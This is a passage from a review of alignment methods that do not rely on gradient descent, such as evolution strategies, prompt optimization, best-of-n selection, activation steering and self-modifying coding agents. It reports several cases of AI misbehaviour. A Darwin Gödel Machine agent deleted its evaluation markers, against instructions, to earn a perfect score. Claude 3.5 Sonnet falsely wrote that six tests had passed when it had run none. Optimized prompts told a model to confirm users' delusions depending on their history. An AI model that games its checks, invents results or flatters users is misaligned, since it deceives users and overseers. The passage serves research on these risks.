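How far the weights move is also a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. Even with the anchor, ES moved the weights more than ten times as far as GRPO did, yet the two methods changed the model's outputs on other tasks by similar amounts. On Countdown, GRPO changed the outputs much more than ES did for the same accuracy. The direction of the random drift seems to matter more than its size, which counts against Abdi and colleagues' explanation.

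All of these tasks have answers that a program can check. Schweighofer and colleagues leave to future work whether ES erodes safety training and whether the anchor would prevent that.

### A test on harmful requests

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), also from Cognizant, studied whether anchored ES can restore safe behaviour that a model has partly lost. They used VibeThinker-3B, a small open model that its developers had tuned for reasoning. It gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful requests, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, the model it was built from.

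Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, provided the reward. For each harmful request, Opus graded the final answer and the visible reasoning from 1 (no real help) to 5 (complete help), and the final answer counted for three quarters of the reward. A refusal earned 0.875 out of 1 if the reasoning before it was fairly harmful (graded 3). For harmless requests, helpful answers were rewarded. ES trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so refusing everything would have earned only half the available reward.

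During training, the model received a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. Without it, all the responses to a difficult request might have been unsafe, leaving the optimizer no better response to favour. Latif and colleagues removed the instruction for the test, because people who download an open model may not use one. They tested the model on 200 harmful requests, with eight responses to each.

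| Model | Unsafe responses | Change in percentage points, 95% interval | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | | 93.0% |
| Plain ES | 13.8% | −3.9 to +0.4 | 91.5% |
| Anchored ES | 9.9% | −7.6 to −3.5 | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | −1.9 to +1.6 | 88.0% |

Anchored ES brought the rate back to about that of Qwen2.5-3B and led the model to give one fewer correct answer in 200 on mathematics. The changes for plain ES and GRPO were small enough to be due to chance.

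The two versions of ES give the cleanest comparison because they differed only in the anchor. The anchored model's rate was 3.8 points lower, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.1. This suggests that limiting drift accounted for much of the reduction, and that using ES was not enough by itself. It is not obvious why anchoring to a less safe model should make the result safer. Latif and colleagues mention that the anchor might preserve internal features the model uses to recognise harmful requests, but they did not test this.

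The comparison with GRPO is much weaker evidence about the optimizers. Both versions of ES trained on 30 requests. GRPO trained on 1,000, four fifths of them harmful, because earlier attempts with 30 to 800 had not produced a comparable improvement. But anchored ES generated more responses during training, 90,000 compared with GRPO's 19,200. Latif and colleagues say they cannot credit the result to the optimizer because of these differences.

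They trained each version only once, so the intervals in the table account for luck in the choice of test requests and responses, but not in training. When they retested the same models, taking the most likely token at each step, GRPO was 3 points worse than the original model in one test and 5.5 points better in another.

Opus supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so if anchored ES had learned to exploit a quirk in Opus's grading, the test would have counted that as an improvement in safety. Earlier experimental versions had been checked against the same 200 requests, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Latif and colleagues did not separately measure how often the models refuse harmless requests, so part of the gain could come from a greater tendency to refuse in general.

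### Evidence from one laboratory

Cognizant AI Lab produced the conciseness test, the reply on forgetting, the safety test, and Dailey and colleagues' explanation of how ES can improve a model from worse candidates. Cognizant presents several of its ES papers as one line of research, and many of the same people wrote them, so their results do not independently confirm one another.

Findings from outside groups have been less favourable, such as Berkeley's on accuracy and forgetting. The exchange seems healthy, though, since Schweighofer and colleagues published their code, confirmed the basic finding against their own method, and thanked Abdi and Gupta for help in reproducing it. The claim about reward hacking has had less scrutiny. It would be more informative if another lab repeated the conciseness test with a learned reward model than if the same lab produced another favourable result.

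### Inner misalignment

Someone who reads a model's outputs during training can spot reward hacking but may miss inner misalignment. Suppose a developer trains an agent to reach the exit of a maze, and in every training maze the exit is beside a green door. The agent could learn to look for exits or to look for green doors. It would earn full reward either way, and the difference would show only in a maze where the green door is somewhere else.

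*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the standard treatment of this problem. It calls the training process the base optimizer, and it calls a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's goal may differ from the base optimizer's, because training selects for good performance and many goals can produce the same performance on the training examples.

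The argument that inner misalignment can arise does not depend on gradients. Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy to natural selection, which favoured reproductive success but produced humans, who pursue many other things. They also describe nearly all training in machine learning as local search, in which they include genetic algorithms as well as gradient descent. They expect some properties of the base optimizer to matter, such as which solutions it can easily reach and whether it favours simple ones. Replacing gradient descent could therefore make inner misalignment more or less likely, but it would not remove the cause.

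#### Selection that follows the gradient

With small mutations, an evolutionary optimizer may be about as likely as gradient descent to learn a given solution. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Stephen Whitelam and colleagues (2021) studied a simple procedure that randomly changes a network's weights, then keeps or rejects the change depending on its effect on the loss. They proved that as the changes become very small, the procedure becomes equivalent to gradient descent with added noise. The noise cancels when averaged over many independent runs, so the average follows gradient descent.

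A procedure that makes small random changes to the weights and keeps only those that lower the loss moves, on average, straight down the gradient. Over a short enough distance the loss is practically a straight slope, so half of all random changes go downhill. In the changes that are kept, movement across the slope is equally likely in either direction and cancels out on average, while movement along the slope is always downhill and adds up. If the typical change to each weight is σ, the average movement per attempt is about 0.4σ.

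A single run can still look very different from gradient descent, because most of each change is perpendicular to the gradient, as in ES. The proof also requires changes small enough that the gradient stays nearly constant. ES on language models does not meet that condition, since Dailey and colleagues found that the usual perturbations eventually made every copy worse than its parent. So the proof makes a large difference between selection and gradient descent less likely, but doesn't rule one out for the methods people use.

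#### A duplicated submodule

Larger changes can separate the two. The alignment researcher Leo Gao has discussed the case of a network that contains the same submodule twice. In one version of such a case, each copy can produce an unwanted behaviour. If the copies have strengths a and b, between 0 and 1, the behaviour appears with strength

$$1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

Suppose a network contains two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough to produce a behaviour. When both copies are at full strength, weakening either one changes nothing, so the derivative with respect to each is zero. Gradient descent then leaves both in place, although removing both would improve the score. An evolutionary method that sometimes deletes large pieces of a network could remove both at once and keep the improvement.

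ES would also behave differently from exact gradient descent here. Its random changes weaken the second copy in about half of the perturbed models, and in those models the strength of the first copy affects the behaviour. With noise of 0.1, the smoothed behaviour has a slope of about 0.02 with respect to the strength of each copy, so ES would gradually weaken both.

The protection against gradient descent is fragile, however. If anything lowers one copy to 0.9, the derivative for the other rises from 0 to 0.1. Gradient descent then weakens the second copy, which increases the derivative for the first, and both decline at a growing rate. The noise in ordinary training would usually start this. It is also unclear why training would create two exact copies of something that lowers the score, unless both were useful for another purpose. The example shows that the optimizer can matter in principle,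 but the redundancy would have to be much more stable for the difference to be important in a real network.

#### Networks found by guessing

If gradient descent were itself strongly biased toward certain solutions, networks found in other ways should generalize differently. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Their most extreme method repeatedly drew random weights until a set classified every training example correctly. On small image-recognition problems with few examples, networks found this way did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent, as did networks trained by another method that used no gradients.

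This evidence suggests that much of what a network learns depends on its architecture and training data, and that most weight settings that fit the data generalize in a similar way, so a different optimizer is less likely to lead to different goals. But guessing is feasible only for very small problems. The experiment also measured accuracy on images like those in training, and the exit-seeking and door-seeking agents would do equally well on such a test.

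A language model also starts its tuning with dispositions from pretraining, and the forgetting results suggest that the choice of optimizer could affect whether these persist. If the reward cannot distinguish two aims, GRPO would tend to leave the model with whichever aim it already had, while plain ES might drift from one towards the other. An anchor would reduce that drift, but it would preserve a bad disposition as firmly as a good one.

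## Shaping behaviour without changing the weights

A developer who worries about what an optimizer might disturb can leave the weights alone and shape the model's behaviour by changing the text it receives, choosing which of its outputs reaches the user, or altering its internal activity while it runs. These methods can't make the weights drift, but the developer has to apply them every time the model runs, and some have side effects.

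### Examples in the prompt

A base model mostly continues text, so a prompt can get an answer from it by making an answer the natural continuation. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested a method of this kind called URIAL, which puts about 1,000 tokens of fixed text before every question. The text first describes an assistant that is helpful, honest and willing to refuse, then gives three sample questions with answers that each open warmly and end with a summary. One question is about the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests alternatives. URIAL only requires being able to send text to the model and receive text back.

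GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the replies from 1 to 5. With URIAL, Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version, and Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for its RLHF version. Llama-2-7B's safety grade rose from 1.57 with a bare template to 4.29 with three examples and 4.97 with eight.

Lin and colleagues had expected something like this because fine-tuning seemed to change so little. They took replies from a tuned Llama 2 model and checked, at each position, which token the base model ranked first given the same preceding text. It matched the tuned model's token 77.7% of the time. The differences were mostly in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". But counting tokens can understate a difference in behaviour, since a reply that starts with "sorry" may refuse a request that the base model would have carried out. They also gave the base model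 the tuned model's opening words, where the two models differ most.

Later tests were less favourable to URIAL. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested it on more models using MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up.

| Model | First answer | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with URIAL | 6.95 | 5.31 |
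| Llama-3.1-8B, developer's tuned version | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 base model with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4, developer's tuned version | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version on first answers for only two of the models, both used by Lin and colleagues in their original test. The follow-up scores were low partly because the examples contained no follow-ups. Adding three two-turn examples raised Llama's score to 6.71, still a point below the tuned model's. Adding more single-turn examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

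Some of the original effect came from URIAL's sampling settings, which always take the most likely token and discourage repetition. With these settings, one base model scored 6.61 on first answers without examples and 7.00 with them.

Examples in the prompt do better against fine-tuning when both methods use the same small dataset. On first answers, Mistral-7B did about equally well either way with up to 50 examples. Llama-3.1-8B did better with 3 to 30 examples in the prompt than with fine-tuning on the same examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to catch up. Fine-tuning was consistently better on follow-ups. So a few examples can replace a small amount of fine-tuning, but they do not match the full process that developers use. Zhao and colleagues did not test safety, so their work does not check the earlier study's high safety grades.

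### Rewriting the prompt automatically

A developer can also search for a good prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use a language model to propose the changes. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the frozen model with it on a few tasks.
2. Collect the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages.
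3. Have a language model read this material, work out what went wrong and write a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same tasks. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and test it on a separate set of problems.

GEPA's search favours prompts that score best in the pool on at least one of those problems, even if their average score is mediocre. A prompt that alone solves a hard problem may contain an instruction worth keeping. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score.

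GEPA needs a model's outputs and their scores but not its weights or probabilities, so it also works on models that a company offers only as a service. It can use richer feedback than RLHF, where a person's preference for reply A over reply B gives the reward model only the choice. GEPA can use the person's written reason, such as "B gave away the customer's address".

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. The scores are percentages.

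| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer, checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA, delegating work without exposing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME-2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

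GEPA averaged 6 points more than GRPO and used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task, compared with GRPO's 24,000. More than nine tenths of the 6-point lead comes from the two tasks that involve searching documents, where a sentence of advice can help a great deal. For example, one optimized prompt told the model to search for the wider region if the first document covered only a small parish. GRPO scored higher on competition mathematics, where the difficulty is harder to put into a sentence.

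GRPO updated only a LoRA adapter in the main comparison, but Agrawal and colleagues found a similar result when it trained all the weights. The number of attempts may matter more. Agrawal and colleagues mention that recent work with GRPO has used up to hundreds of thousands, so the comparison mainly shows that GEPA learns more from a small number.

GEPA can also lower a model's accuracy. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues started it from a defective prompt for GSM8K school mathematics, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. The paper presents a competing method, but the case shows that a language model can misdiagnose a failure and then build on its mistake.

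#### Reading a bad goal

If training rewards the wrong thing, an optimized prompt might reveal it more clearly than billions of weights would. Caleb Biddulph and colleagues tested this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, using three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the reward favoured agreeing with users' delusions if they had trusted AI advice before, but not if they were sceptical. The prompt GEPA produced explicitly told the model to check the user's history, then debunk the claim for a sceptic and confirm it for a believer.

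Optimized prompts that led to frequent reward hacking described the hack in a significant majority of cases. Models that learned to hack through reinforcement learning mentioned the hack less consistently in their visible reasoning. Biddulph and colleagues had chosen settings in which a model could hack without reasoning about it first, which put visible reasoning at a disadvantage in the comparison. They then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions from the prompts, which generally reduced hacking and improved performance on the intended task.

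However, the prompt contains only what the search had to add. If the frozen model already exploits a reward without being told to, the prompt may not mention this, as happened in an early version of one setting. In a few other cases, odd phrases left over after the deletions still caused some hacking. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so developers would sometimes have to accept a lower score in exchange for readability.

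Readable text can also have unexpected effects. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find instructions that made GPT-5 Mini fail. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary prompt cut the model's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because it started copying a placeholder where the answer should go. A reviewer looking for harmful instructions would probably have approved that prompt.

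### Choosing among outputs

Best-of-n sampling also leaves the prompt unchanged. The model produces n replies to the same request, a reward model or a person scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This takes n times as much computation, but it needs only samples from the model.

The three-reply example from the first section shows how selection approximates RLHF's target distribution. The last column gives that distribution for β = 1.

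| Reply | Reward | Original model | Best of 3 | Best of 100 | RLHF target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 0% | 17.9% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 38.7% | 0% | 29.2% |
| C | 2 | 20% | 48.8% | 100% | 52.9% |

The chance that all three draws are A is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The chance that all three are A or B is 0.8³, or 51.2%, so best-of-3 returns C 48.8% of the time. On RLHF's objective, best-of-3 scores 1.00, just below the target's 1.03. Best-of-100 almost always returns C and scores worse than the original model. So n plays much the same role as β, with a larger n corresponding to a weaker penalty for leaving the original distribution.

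#### The bound on KL divergence

With best-of-n, a developer can limit the KL divergence without knowing any output probabilities. Suppose that every reply is individually very unlikely and no two have the same score. Let u be the fraction of the original model's replies that score no higher than the selected one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, values near 1 are more likely, and selection multiplies a reply's original probability by nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

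$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n over the selected replies. The formula gives 3.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 100 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. In the table, the best-of-100 distribution is only 1.6 nats from the original, because reply C started at 20% and can't rise above 100%. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, where a model is unlikely to produce the same reply twice. Beirami and colleagues also proved that a best-of-n reply beats a single ordinary reply at most n/(n+1) of the time when both are judged by the same score, which is 80% for four draws and 99% for a hundred.

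The bound holds for any model and any reward, but a small KL divergence does not guarantee safety, because each extra sample is another chance to draw and select a rare output that exploits the reward.

#### How close selection comes to RLHF

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the replies, while RLHF's target distribution also depends on how far apart their rewards are. For example, doubling every reward changes RLHF's target, but the same reply is still the best of three. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the formulas for the two distributions. They are identical if the reward is a suitable multiple of log u, and for other rewards best-of-n approximates RLHF's target.

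Best-of-n sampling often closely approximates KL-constrained reinforcement learning. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two become equivalent in the limit, under strong assumptions about how the model generates text. In numerical tests with more than 1,000 possible outputs and up to 1,000 draws, the best-of-n distribution was always within 0.01 nats of the optimum for the same KL budget. With fewer than ten outputs, the gap was sometimes larger but stayed below 0.5 nats.

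A small change makes best-of-n selection converge on RLHF's target. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that draws n replies, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). As n grows, the KL divergence from the target shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the three replies above, the paper's bound puts it below 0.01 nats at n = 100, whereas ordinary best-of-100 favours high-reward replies far more than the target does.

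#### Guided decoding

Choosing among whole replies is wasteful when a reply has many parts. If a reply has ten sentences and each has an even chance of being good, only about one reply in 1,000 is good throughout. If the system instead draws ten candidates for each sentence and keeps the best before moving on, it gets ten good sentences 99% of the time, while generating about as much text as ten full replies. Beirami and colleagues say that selecting block by block generally achieves a similar balance of reward and KL divergence with about a tenth as many candidates.

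Guided decoding steers a reply while the model is still writing it. This requires a score for unfinished text, but a good opening sentence may still lead to a bad reply. Developers therefore often train a separate network to predict the final reward, as in Agentic Monte Carlo.

### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering changes the numbers that a model computes between its input and output. The developer collects pairs of texts, one showing a behaviour such as flattery and the other its opposite, and records the activations that each produces at a chosen layer. The average difference gives a direction v:

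$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right), \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the two texts in a pair, x is the activation while the model writes a reply, and α sets the strength. A positive α increases the behaviour and a negative α suppresses it. The calculation uses only subtraction and averaging. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) uses hundreds of varied pairs, because the difference within a single pair also reflects that pair's wording.

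Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) automate the collection. The procedure starts from a plain-language description of a character trait and takes the difference between the mean activations with and without that trait, which gives a direction for it, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers can also monitor a model by measuring how strongly its activations point in that direction, or use a negative α to counter a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

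Steering requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give to outside users. It is easy to reverse, since setting α to zero restores the original model exactly. But while active, it can change far more than the developer intended.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour affects others, using 67 behaviours in three open models. They steered one behaviour at a time while another language model graded all 67 on a four-point scale. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed the grades by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the effects. A trade-off between elaborate and terse replies accounted for much of the pattern in the side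 effects.

Some side effects were asymmetrical. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues also found that a new direction's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusals, although developers sometimes treat a low similarity as reassuring. In 68% to 78% of cases, their forecasting method, which uses only the unsteered model, correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease.

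In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) asked how strongly a developer can steer a model before its general ability suffers. For seven behaviours in four models, including flattery and refusal, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on three standard tests within a set limit, then tried that strength on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5.

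The first figure probably overstates the damage, because a setting passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval was within the budget. On a test of 1,500 questions, a setting that changed 5% of the answers, half for better and half for worse, would have an uncertainty of about 1 point, so it could fail even if it did no harm on average. More worryingly, some settings that passed still damaged abilities outside the three tests, and changes measured on two-option questions did not always carry over to free writing.

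### Models that gradient descent never trained

These methods compute no weight gradients, but nearly all the experiments used language models that gradient descent had already trained. How well each method would work on models trained in other ways depends on what it requires of the model.

| Method | Access | What the system must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Text in, text out | An ability to follow language |
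| Automatic prompt rewriting | The same, plus scores | An ability to follow language |
| Best-of-n | Outputs and a score | Varied outputs |
| Guided decoding | Partial outputs and a score for them | Outputs built in steps |
| Activation steering | Internal activity, to read and change | Activations in which the behaviour has a consistent direction |

Selection is the easiest method to apply to models not trained by gradient descent. A route planner could propose 20 routes and a person could choose one, however the planner works. If the planner always returns the same route, running it 20 times achieves nothing, so the developer would have to vary its settings or ask for its 20 best routes. The formula for the KL divergence produced by selection assumes independent random draws, so it would not apply to such a list.

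Prompting will not work on systems that can't interpret natural-language instructions, such as route planners or MYCIN. A language model trained entirely by evolution strategies might follow prompts once it had learned language.

Steering requires a network, but it doesn't depend on which optimizer trained it. A developer can average and shift the activations of a forward-forward network, for example. It is an open question whether that network's concepts would line up with directions in activation space as neatly as they do in large transformers. In a program, the nearest equivalent to steering is changing a variable.

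### Whether a frozen model can gain anything new

One objection to all of these methods is that they only draw out what the model can already do. This is literally true of best-of-n, which can't return a reply that the model would never produce and needs about a million draws to find one that appears once in a million. The original model must therefore give enough probability to high-reward replies, a condition that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) calls coverage.

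RLHF's target has the same limit, because it multiplies the original probabilities, and a probability of zero stays zero. In practice, training can make a rare good reply slightly more common at each step, so later samples contain it more often, while best-of-n samples from the original model every time. Guided decoding is in between. In the ten-sentence example, it reliably assembles a reply that the model would otherwise write about once in 1,000 attempts.

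Prompts can add information. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a specialised AMD chip and measured how well the programs used the hardware. The programs scored 4.25% when the model worked on its own and 16.33% when it could look up technical manuals. During GEPA's search, error messages triggered lookups in the manuals, and the useful advice went into the prompt. A single prompt from this search raised the score to 26.85% with no manuals available at run time. These are early results, but the prompt evidently contained information that GPT-4o had not been using, much of it from outside the model. The model still needed enough skill to apply the advice.

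Steering seems more limited, since it adds a direction taken from the model's own activations. Ong and colleagues could not reliably steer 15 to 20 of their 67 behaviours, depending on the model. Some of those failures may come from the choice of layer or example texts rather than from an ability the model lacks.

For alignment, the objection often matters less than it seems. A pretrained language model can usually already answer honestly or refuse politely, and the difficulty is getting it to do so consistently. The objection is more serious for a system without pretraining, which may have no considerate behaviour to select.

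A frozen model also keeps its bad behaviour. If 90% of its replies to some request are harmful, all ten candidates in a best-of-ten selection will be harmful 35% of the time, and the scorer can then only return the least harmful one. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the prompt, the selection or the steering.

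## Human feedback for evolved programs and self-modifying agents

A frozen language model usually works inside a larger program that chooses the text it receives, runs the tools it calls and stores notes. That program can change without any change to the weights, when an automatic search rewrites it or the agent edits itself. Gradients cannot be computed through these changes, but people guided similar systems with their judgements long before RLHF.

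### Breeding by eye

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins described a program that draws branching figures, which he called biomorphs, from a short list of numbers. It shows the user several mutated copies of a figure, the user picks one, and the program mutates that one next. This procedure is called interactive evolution. The user judges only how the figures look, once per generation, and does not need to know what the numbers do.

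User fatigue limits the method. A choice among 16 figures provides at most 4 bits of information, so a user who makes 100 choices looks at 1,600 figures to provide at most 400 bits. Hideyuki Takagi's 2001 survey of interactive evolution treats fatigue as a central problem, and developers usually respond with small populations and short runs. The website Picbreeder instead spread the work over many people by letting visitors continue evolving pictures that others had bred. Small neural networks drew the pictures, and mutation changed the networks' structure as well as their weights.

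### Learning what the judge prefers

A program can also save human effort by learning to predict people's judgements, as a reward model does. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag applied this approach to robots in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). They were motivated by swarms, where nobody can easily write a reward for the individual robot or simulate the whole group accurately. A robot demonstrates a behaviour, an expert ranks it against earlier demonstrations, and a program fits a score to the rankings. A search then uses the score to find the next behaviour to demonstrate.

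The score applies to what the robot does, not to its weights. The program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into recurring states, such as turning right with a wall close by on the left, and records the share of time the robot spends in each. If μ is this list of shares, the search maximizes

$$F(\mu) = w \cdot \mu + \alpha\, E(\mu)$$

Here w holds the weights fitted to the expert's rankings, E measures how much the behaviour differs from the most similar one already demonstrated, and α sets how much that difference counts. Christiano and colleagues later said this group's rewards relied on hand-coded features, but here the program derived the features from the robot's readings.

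μ cannot be calculated from the robot's network weights alone, because the robot has to run before anyone knows how it will spend its time. Akrour and colleagues therefore ruled out gradient methods and used a (1+λ) evolution strategy, which runs λ random variations of the current best policy and moves towards the best. Their 2011 method thus already combined human comparisons, a learned score and an optimizer without a differentiable path from the score to the policy.

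The last term in F adds a bonus for moving away from everything the expert has seen. RLHF's KL penalty does the opposite because RLHF starts from a pretrained language model that is worth staying close to, whereas the robot starts with random weights. Random policies were so uninteresting that an expert could hardly rank them, so the program picked the first two demonstrations for their variety.

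The expert gives one new ranking per demonstration, and the method had to work with between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number further by choosing demonstrations whose ranking would be most useful. The paper tested this on two small problems, driving a car up a mountain and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. After about 15 rankings, APRIL matched a method that had started from an expert's demonstration. CMA-ES, which had no learned model of the preferences, did not catch up within the demonstrations allowed. The learned score therefore seems to have saved many judgements, but the tests used a formula in place of the expert, so they left out human inconsistency and boredom.

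In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) asked human trainers to signal approval or disapproval of an agent's actions as they happened. In their framework, TAMER, the agent learns a function that predicts the trainer's signal for each possible action, and normally takes the action with the highest prediction. It ignores the task's own score. It also does not add up future rewards, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the consequences. If the trainer gives no signal, the function does not change, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

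For the Tetris experiments, Knox and Stone gave trainers about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes with the agent. In the earlier *TAMER* (2008), the agent averaged more than 50 cleared lines by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer.

Knox and Stone fitted the function by gradient descent on a linear model, so their method isn't entirely gradient-free. But the framework also works with other learners that can update as signals arrive, and the agent picks the action the function scores highest, which requires no differentiable policy. Timing was a bigger obstacle because a trainer can label each action when actions are several seconds apart, but with several actions per second, the program has to estimate which of them the trainer was approving. Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but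 they had not tested this.

### Language models that rewrite code

Random mutation works badly on ordinary code, because most random edits break it. A language model can propose edits that usually make sense. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines such proposals with evolutionary selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the loop:

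1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate.
2. The system takes some of the better programs from its collection and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to them.
4. The system compiles and runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best correct programs join the collection, and the loop returns to step 2.

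The selection also preserves variety, for instance by keeping programs of different lengths, so that the descendants of one early success don't take over.

Human judgement enters through the evaluator rather than through people judging the candidates, and the evaluator can take a long time to get right. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only by seeing results. The evolutionary loop needs only a score for each program, so a reward model or a person could supply it when nobody can write an evaluator.

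The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar loop to the agent that does the rewriting. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, named it after a theoretical machine that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change helps. Theirs replaces the proof with a test. It begins with one coding agent, built around a frozen language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round then has four steps:

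1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents. High scores make an agent more likely to be chosen, and existing offspring make it less likely, so a middling agent that nobody has built on still has a chance.
2. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
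4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the frozen model, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of SWE-bench programming tasks, up from 20.0%. It could replace a specific piece of text, whereas the original agent had to overwrite the whole file. It also made several attempts at a problem and had a model choose among them. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet inside the two agents, the original scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. So the search's improvements to the surrounding program weren't specific to one set of weights.

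*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that vary the loop: the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on whole lines of descent, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

People could in principle take over the scoring in such a system. Eighty agents in two weeks is well within the number of rankings Akrour and colleagues expected from one expert. But an agent is harder to judge than a short robot run. If each agent attempts 60 tasks, as the more promising ones did, a person would have to read 4,800 attempts to see all the work.

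### An agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tried their system on a problem other than coding ability. With a very long input, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as ordinary text, without running anything. In one transcript, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had not run any. The researchers tried to use the system to evolve an agent that didn't do this.

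The agents' scores depended on markers that their code inserted into the log whenever they really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding this and, once it had, up to 2 for using tools in every call to the model. One lineage improved the detection of false tool calls, removed them from the output, and reached a score of 1.67.

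Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The checker then found no imitation markers, but the model could still invent tool results. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking code from the agents, because this kind of cheating happened more often when agents could read it.

Evolutionary search produced programs that exploited flaws in their scoring long before language models wrote the mutations. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected examples for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) by asking researchers on mailing lists. In one, programs had to produce output that matched a set of target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and the rest of the population. In another, an automatic repair tool that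 had to fix a faulty sorting program made it return an empty list, which counts as sorted. Researchers volunteered these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such failures are.

The file-deleting program and the marker-deleting agent both succeeded because they could alter something that the scoring depended on. A language model normally has no access to its reward model when it answers a prompt, but an agent that edits its own code may be able to change the tools used to evaluate it.

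### Drift while the weights stay fixed

A change in the surrounding program can also undo the effects of safety training, even when the model's weights stay the same. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* by asking agents for harmful code before and after the agents had improved themselves on ordinary programming tasks.

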